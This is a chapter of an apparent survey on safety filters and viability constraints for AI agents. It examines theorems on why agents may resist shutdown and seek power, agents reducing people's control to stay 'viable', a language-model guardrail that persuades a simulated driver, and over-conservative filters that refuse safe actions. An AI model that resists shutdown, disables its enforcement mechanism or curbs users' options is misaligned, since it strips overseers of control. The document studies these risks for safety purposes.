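### Do capable agents resist being switched off?

Even if the safety specification treats shutdown as harmless, the agent's task may reward staying on. Turner and colleagues studied this with reward functions, which assign a reward to each state. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being off. If the ten rewards all differ, the off state gets the highest one in only a tenth of the possible ways to assign them. In the other nine-tenths, the best policy avoids shutdown.

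Turner and colleagues prove more general versions of this result for finite environments. They define a state's power roughly as the reward the best policy could obtain from it, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of ½, and being able to choose which of two states to settle in has a power of ⅔. Most reward functions favour keeping such choices open. This tendency isn't always harmful, because it also gives a robot in a room with a vase a reason not to break the vase straight away.

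The theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues caution that the theorems don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal behaviour and find similar tendencies in many decision-makers whose choices can be redirected by giving them a different target.

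#### Objections to the counting argument

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting reward functions reveals little about what an agent will do, because the agent pursues the goals it has and isn't influenced by rearranged versions of them. The usefulness of power also doesn't show how far an agent would go to get it. Money helps with most people's goals, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown becomes a threat mainly in agents that already want something catastrophic, and that the theorems don't show agents will want that.

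His most relevant objection concerns the design of the safe stop. Suppose the designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states and the agent could settle in nine other places, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 91% of the possible arrangements of rewards. By the original reasoning, most agents would then choose to stay there. If that is right, the problem has an easy solution. But if a capable agent would see that all 91 states amount to the same thing, then the number of states was never good evidence about shutdown either.

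The second answer is more plausible. An agent that earns its reward by completing tasks earns nothing in Dreamland, however many rooms it has. But then an incentive to stay on follows directly from the reward, without the counting argument. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly derives a cost of human override from assumptions about the agent's persistence, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. It concedes that predicting behaviour requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

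Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He proves that power is useful for most possible goals in a more general setting, where the agent makes choices in a finite decision tree. He also proves that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, which limits the result's use for prediction. The result is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

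This matters for premise 4 because the viability rule also loosens as ability grows. A very capable agent may have a safe continuation from almost every state, but it may also have the clearest incentive to avoid the one that ends in shutdown. An enforced stop makes the agent's willingness less important, but only if the agent can't disable the enforcement mechanism. Designers therefore have to include that mechanism in the state and count its loss as a failure, as in the last row of the shutdown table.

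### Other people as disturbances

The definition of the robust viable set treats other people as disturbances. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) calls this set the discriminating kernel, and *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) describes it as the controller's "victory domain".

An agent enlarges its robust viable set whenever it makes people more predictable or less able to interfere. Unlike other disturbances, such as wind, people usually want to keep their options. Suppose an agent manages an account that holds 100 units and must never fall below 20. The user's card allows payments of up to 90 in total, and the agent can lower that limit. If the agent leaves the limit alone, the user could bring the balance down to 10. The only viable action is therefore to lower the limit, even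 if the user has no intention of spending 90.

Designers can counter this by listing the loss of people's control as a failure. They could also calculate the viable set as if people kept their full range of choices whatever the agent did. The agent would then gain nothing by influencing people, but fewer states would count as viable, and the account in this example would not be one of them. Turner and colleagues cite earlier research on games between a human and a software agent, in which agents that minimised the human's influence over the future behaved as adversaries, while agents that maximised it were helpful.

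#### Persuading a reluctant driver

*From Refusal to Recovery* includes an experiment in which the guardrail, ReGuard, can act only by influencing a person. The person steers a simulated car among obstacles, and ReGuard gives advice in words when its safety value for the driver's intended action is too low. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, plays the driver. In one version the driver has no particular character, and in the other it follows advice only if the advice convinces it that the matter is especially urgent.

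| Driver | Advice | Reached the goal safely | Failed | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular character | None | 44.9% | 54.7% | – |
| No particular character | ReGuard | 64.2% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Reluctant | None | 26.4% | 67.8% | – |
| Reluctant | ReGuard | 41.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

ReGuard adapted its wording to the driver. In one example, it told the ordinary driver that steering left would lead towards the goal, but warned the reluctant driver of the danger ahead and put the direction in capital letters. In a separate test with advice at every step, ReGuard's training made more difference for the reluctant driver, who succeeded in 53.3% of runs with ReGuard and 42.9% with the untrained model it is based on. For the ordinary driver, the difference was 2.5 percentage points.

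The adviser's prompt included the correct steering direction, so the experiment tests how well the adviser can phrase a warning, not whether it knows which way to steer. How real drivers would react is also unknown. The adviser's influence is benign here because the obstacles are real and the driver benefits from avoiding them. But the safety training measured only the distance to obstacles and road edges, so it would have rewarded an exaggerated warning just as much if the driver obeyed it.

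### Two agents and one account

Suppose now that two agents share the account of 100 units with its floor of 20, and that each may spend up to 50. If either agent spends 50 and the other spends nothing, 50 units remain. If both spend 50, the account is empty. Each payment is safe alone and the pair is not, because safety depends on the sum:

u₁ + u₂ ≤ 80,

where u₁ and u₂ are the two payments. Two perfect filters, one for each agent, would both approve a payment of 50 if they read the balance at the same moment. The table compares this with three other arrangements for a single round of payments.

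| Arrangement | Most that each agent can spend | Lowest possible balance |
|---|---|---|
| Each filter ignores the other agent | 50 | 0 |
| Each filter assumes the other agent will spend 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Each agent has a fixed share | 40 | 20 |
| One filter handles the requests in turn | 50 for the first, then 30 | 20 |

The worst-case assumption leaves 20 units unused that the agents could have spent safely. It also fails over multiple rounds. If the other agent can spend 50 every round, it can push the balance below the floor by itself in the second round, so the first agent's only viable action is to lock it out. Fixed shares avoid that conflict but rule out safe combinations such as 50 and 20. A single filter for the whole account permits every safe combination because it updates the balance before checking the next request.

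Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, argues that survival in such games depends on all the players' strategies together. Whether there is a combination of strategies that avoids failure depends on the states, the available actions and their effects, but not on the players' payoffs. Rewards and penalties therefore can't create a safe combination where none exists, and the players may not choose one even if it does exist.

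Kirk illustrates this with a bank whose reserves are so low that one more withdrawal of d units will exhaust them. A depositor who withdraws gets d immediately. One who waits pays a cost c, and then receives d if the bank survives or a smaller amount l if it fails. If the chance of failure is q, waiting is worth

d − c − q(d − l),

which is less than d whenever waiting costs anything. Kirk assumes that some depositors are "weak", meaning that waiting is expensive for them. If each of 100 depositors has a 5% chance of being weak and every weak depositor withdraws, the bank fails with a probability of at least 99.4%, even if all the others want it to survive. Kirk calls this a viability veto.

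Once the balance of the shared account has fallen to 60, either agent can break the floor with a payment of 50, however careful the other agent is. A careful agent can't prevent this by choosing its own actions well, but a filter on the account can, by refusing the payment whichever agent requests it.

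## What the constraint costs in capability

Premise 5 was that the actions that remain open are enough for useful work. The filter on the shared account passes this test easily, because it refuses only payments that would break the floor. Most filters also refuse actions that would have been safe. An agent can lose capability in four ways:

1. Some actions really are unviable, and any rule that prevents failure has to refuse them.
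2. The computed viable set contains errors, so the filter refuses some viable actions too.
3. Designers add a margin because they don't know exactly what each action will do.
4. A familiarity constraint refuses actions that are rare in the data, whether or not they are dangerous.

On a dry road, the car heading for the wall at 20 m/s can stop in 40 metres under full braking. A coarse grid that rounds to the safe side might add 5 metres. Covering a wet road, where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², adds another 27. If no recorded driver came closer than 100 metres at that speed, a familiarity constraint adds 28 more. The filter now brakes at 100 metres, although the car needs only 40 to avoid the wall. A finer grid, a test of the road surface and more varied recordings would each recover a different part of the other 60.

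### Three measures of cost

The forbidden share is the proportion of state-action pairs that the filter refuses. The intervention rate is how often the filter blocks an action the agent proposes, which Baheri and Wei count per 100 executed calls. Task success is the proportion of runs in which the agent completes the task without a failure. *When World Models Lie* also counts the runs that end in neither success nor failure, which distinguishes a filter that stalls the robot from one that lets it fail.

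The measures can differ widely. In Baheri and Wei's simulated file system, the filter forbade about 4% of the possible pairs. It never intervened against the scripted agent, but it blocked 6.5 proposals per 100 calls from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 43.4 from the 3-billion-parameter one. The intervention rate therefore depends on the agent as well as the filter. The share of forbidden pairs doesn't depend on the agent, but it counts an action that no task needs the same as one that every task needs.

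### Refusing actions that really are unviable

According to Hsu and colleagues' proposition, an agent behind a perfect filter can perform as well as the best safe controller. The proposition does not establish whether an agent can learn to perform that well. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that it can. During training, a blocked action has the same effect as its replacement, so the learner can treat the filter as part of its environment. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type therefore also converges with the filter in place.

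The theorem requires a perfect filter, a start inside the viable set and dynamics that stay the same. It also compares the agent only with the best safe policy. If the only way to finish a task leads out of the viable set, the agent can't finish it, however good the filter is.

Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a small simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast along a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter relied on a learned safety value function. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a safe stop. The simulation-based filter had no violations in any of five training runs per task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than the two methods without a filter.

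With either filter, the car's final reward matched or exceeded what it earned without one. On the circle task, the car trained with the simulating filter earned significantly more than the unfiltered car and learned faster. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the reward encouraging high speed, which leads an unfiltered learner into the wall, where the run ends. The filter removed those attempts, so more of the training data came from useful driving. On the other task, the car could often reach the goal without going near an obstacle, and the filter made little difference to how fast it learned.

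Baheri and Wei's filter likewise made the 3-billion-parameter model more successful, because it let the model try again after a refusal. They note that a filter that ended the task at the first refusal would not have produced this gain.

A filter can raise success if the blocked action would have ruined the task and the agent can find a safe alternative. Part of the gain comes from the definition of success, which excludes runs with a violation. Where a dangerous shortcut usually works, a filter will lower the number of tasks the agent finishes, even if it raises the number it finishes safely.

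### Errors in the computed set

A learned safety value function labels some unsafe states as safe. The simplest correction is to raise the value a state needs for the filter to treat it as safe, as *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* does with its error bound δ. This excludes safe states all along the boundary, even where the learned function was accurate. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* therefore evaluates a verified filter by its calibrated safe set volume, the proportion of the state space that still counts as safe after the correction.

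*ConDR* (2026) compares this correction with training a network to err on the safe side from the start. In a standard problem with two aircraft, a collision is unavoidable from 8.6% of the state space. The researchers shifted each network's threshold until all the networks missed the same small share of these states. ConDR's networks then marked less of the state space as unsafe than the older networks did. On a problem with six variables, the difference almost disappeared. When the researchers used the networks as filters, the older ones could match ConDR's safety after a shift only by intervening more often.

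#### When the model has lost the relevant information

A latent safety filter can also be too strict because its world model has dropped information the filter needs to judge safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a November 2026 study by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, measures the resulting loss of capability.

The researchers group similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the proportion of safe recorded transitions that share a cell with at least one unsafe transition. Suppose 40 out of 100 safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject every unsafe transition only if it also rejects those 40 safe ones. The overlap, 40%, is therefore the smallest proportion of safe transitions that such a filter can reject if it accepts no unsafe ones.

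In the experiment, a planner steered a ball through a U-shaped maze that contained a block in a random place. The filter received camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images showed the block. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

- a classifier on top of an ordinary world model, which had learned only to predict what happens next;
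- a classifier on a world model that had also learned to predict the safety labels;
- a classifier on a separate encoder, trained on the safety labels alone.

Each filter's threshold was set to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The table includes a reference filter that was given the block's true position.

| Filter | Overlap | Safe recorded actions refused | Goals reached | Runs that ended in a contact |
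|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Reference with the full state | – | 26% | 74% | 3% |
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The goal column covers only runs in which the block didn't cut the ball off from the goal. The separate encoder preserved the planner's success and prevented most contacts, while the other two designs roughly halved its success. The planner runs with the separate encoder used a slightly stricter classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions.

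The ordinary world model had dropped the block from its representation. Mootz and colleagues showed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model distinguished none of the pairs, while the filter on the separate encoder distinguished 86%. The 2% limit did not reveal this failure because it held for unsafe actions overall, even though the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block.

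The overlap is better for ranking the designs than for predicting how many safe actions each one refuses. It depends on the size of the cells, and with twice as many latent cells it fell to 37% for the separate encoder. A trained classifier can also distinguish transitions within a cell, so the real filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. Even the reference filter refused 26% of safe actions, which shows that a mediocre classifier also causes needless refusals. The study covers one maze and one world model, and its limit on errors applies to the random actions in the recordings, not to those a planner chooses.

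### Allowing for uncertainty

In the same maze, the filters refuse far more safe actions as the threshold is tightened to let through fewer unsafe ones. When 20% of unsafe actions get through, the filters on the ordinary world model and on the separate encoder both refuse about 4% of safe ones. At 2%, the world-model filter refuses 30% and the encoder filter refuses 16%. At 0.2%, they refuse 67% and 28%. An agent that must almost never fail therefore needs a much better representation than one that may fail occasionally, or its filter will block most safe actions.

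Statistical caution also limits what an agent can do. Baheri and Wei built a filter for a grid of 49 cells with a harmful block of nine in the middle. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, and its moves sometimes slipped. The filter had to keep the risk of entering the block within 16 steps below 10%. It forbade 50.5% of the state-action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used every sample instead of discarding the surplus.

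The filter certified a risk of at most 7.2%, but the exact worst case was 0.9%, so most of the permitted risk went unused. Although the filter forbade half of all pairs, it did not impair performance on this task, because a competent agent walked around the block without ever proposing a forbidden move. The program that built the filter had prioritized removing moves that the task rarely uses, such as steps towards the block.

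With more data, such a filter has less uncertainty to allow for, so it forbids fewer moves. The exact worst-case risk therefore rose from an average of 0.2% with 2,500 logged episodes to 0.8% with 12,000, still far below the 10% limit.

Some designers leave a margin without calculating it, by using entropy regularisation, which favours states with many viable actions. Massiani and colleagues found in their experiments that strengthening this preference can make parts of the state space unreachable. If every path to the goal is risky, the agent may never complete the task. The hopping robots that stood still kept collecting the reward for not having fallen, and Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour of all.

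### The demand for familiarity

Kang and colleagues directly measured how much capability an agent loses by staying in familiar states. They varied the density threshold of their Lyapunov density model, which keeps the agent in states where its training data are dense. They expressed each threshold as a percentile of the training data, from 0 for the loosest to 100 for the strictest. The task was to move a one-legged hopper to a target position.

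| Threshold | What the hopper did | Reward | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fell over | Low | High |
| 50 | Hopped to the target | High | Lower |
| 100 | Stood still | Low | Low |

When the constraint was loose, the planner exploited errors in its learned model, so tightening the constraint made the hopper both safer and more successful. Tightening it past the middle of the range ruled out movements that the task required. Kang and colleagues describe the threshold as a knob that lets the user trade off protection against flexibility. They found the best setting by trying many, and the hopper fell at some of them, so an agent that must not fail needs another way to choose the threshold.

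#### Five filters built from the same logs

Baheri and Wei's file-system experiment compares a familiarity rule with filters that also estimate consequences. They built five filters from the same 4,000 logged episodes and tested each with a competent agent and with an adversary that chose the most harmful permitted calls.

| Filter | State-call pairs forbidden | Harm with an adversary | Success of the competent agent |
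|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | 80.2% | 0% | 99% |
| Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 8.3% | 0% | 99% |
| Robust filter | 4.2% | 0% | 99% |
| Treats the observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | 100% | 99% |

The two filters that forbade nothing failed because they treated harm as impossible when the logs contained none. With either one, the adversary did harm every time. The familiarity rule prevented harm but forbade about 77 of the 96 pairs, compared with about four for the robust filter.

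The robust filter could be so much more permissive because engineers had given it more information. Besides the facts about the agent's situation that all five filters used, it had the engineers' list of each call's possible outcomes and their definition of harm. The familiarity rule used only how often each pair appeared, so it could not distinguish rare harmless pairs from rare dangerous ones.

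The test couldn't have shown the familiarity rule lowering the success rate, because the competent agent did the same task as the agent in the logs, in the same way. It never proposed a rare call, so none of the filters intervened and the success column shows no loss. A new task would probably require some of the 77 forbidden pairs. Developers want capable agents largely for work that nobody has logged, and for that work the share of forbidden pairs is more informative than the success rate.

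### New content and new effects

A familiarity constraint can apply to what an agent writes or to what its actions do. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

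A text that makes an original argument does not appear in the training data. A density threshold on whole outputs could block it, as it would block almost any long text. A threshold on each token would allow the routine lines, but it could block any step that the model's earlier training made very improbable, and an original argument may need such steps.

A viability rule depends on effects instead, and the effects here were ordinary. To find and check a proof of this kind, an agent has to write files, use computing time and run a proof checker. On an isolated computer with a spending limit, it can do all of this without coming close to an unrecoverable state. If the proof had been wrong, the checker would have rejected it, and the loss would have been time and money.

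The checks did not depend on whether the text looked familiar. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem is exactly the standard statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nobody tested either kind of safety filter on this work, so the example illustrates the difference between the two rules but does not measure it.

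Conversely, familiar content can have harmful effects. The false tip to the Philadelphia police used ordinary sentences in an ordinary form, so a rule requiring text to be familiar would probably not have stopped it.

| | Harmless effect | Harmful effect |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar content | Paying a routine invoice | Sending the police a false tip |
| New content | Proving an open conjecture | Exploiting an unknown software flaw |

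A safety rule has to separate the columns of this table, whereas a rule based on how familiar the content is separates only the rows. Separating the columns is hard for text whose effect depends on its readers. A new method of breaking encryption could take the form of a proof in an isolated folder, and a filter that tracked only files and spending would treat it like any other theorem. Designers can address this by treating publication as a separate action that needs its own review. The agent can then think freely, but reviewers still have to judge what readers could do with the result.

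### Enlarging the permitted set safely

An agent can recover some of the lost capability by collecting more data within the permitted set. This works if similar states are similarly safe. Suppose a state counts as safe if its safety score is at least zero, and the score changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance between states. If tests show that one state scores at least 6, every state within a distance of 3 must also be safe. The agent can then visit those states, test them and extend the set again. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves by induction that such an agent visits only safe states, with at least a chosen probability, if it starts in a safe set and its confidence bounds hold.

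Setting L too high out of caution can stop this growth. With L = 6, the same test certifies only states within a distance of 1, so the set never grows if the nearest untested state is 2 away.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, apply the idea to the viable set itself. Their method repeats these steps:

1. For each state and action, the model lists every next state that it cannot yet rule out.
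2. A program computes the largest set of state-action pairs in which every listed outcome leaves the agent another permitted action.
3. The agent tries the pairs in this set and records what really happens.
4. The program deletes listed outcomes outside the set if they would require the dynamics to change faster than L allows.

Each round can only shrink the lists and enlarge the set. Yang, Zheng and Li prove that the process converges to an equilibrium, where more exploration no longer improves the model and the set stops growing. In their experiments, the agent never violated a constraint.

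The share of the viable set that the agent recovered varied greatly. In one task, the agent controlled an object on a line by setting its acceleration. With L at its true value of 1.73, it recovered the entire largest possible set in eight rounds. With L at 1.90, it needed ten. With L at 2.00, it stopped after two rounds with about 1% of the set. It also ended below 1% when the region it knew exactly at the start was too small. On a pendulum, the method levelled off at about 52%. Yang and colleagues suggest that safe exploration may be unable to reach the rest, or that their approximate way of deleting outcomes may have kept too many.

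Designers rarely know L in advance. Yang and colleagues advise starting with an estimate that is too high and lowering it gradually, but never below the true value. In practice, someone has to decide when to stop lowering it, and the guarantee depends on that decision.

Learning takes time even when the set does grow. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) points out that the best policy may be outside the permitted set at first, because the agent has to assume the worst model that is still plausible. Earlier methods typically expanded the set without regard to reward before working on the task, so performance can be arbitrarily poor during the expansion. The paper's method adds an exploration bonus to the task reward, so that the agent enlarges the set while it works on the task.

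All of this may be of little help to agents that use tools. Yang and colleagues prove that a permitted set can grow only if data from inside it also reduce uncertainty outside it. Gentle braking provides evidence about harder braking because the two actions are similar. But there is no obvious way to measure how similar reading a file is to deleting it, and a thousand safe reads provide almost no evidence about what a deletion would do. An agent behind a strict filter could therefore work for years without producing the data that would justify relaxing the filter.

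To get the missing evidence, engineers can try the blocked calls on a copy of the system, or a mentor can make them when they are needed, though the agent then has to ask the mentor questions, as described earlier. A copy works well for files and databases, because they respond as the originals would, but less well for messages to people, because a simulated recipient may not react as a real one would.
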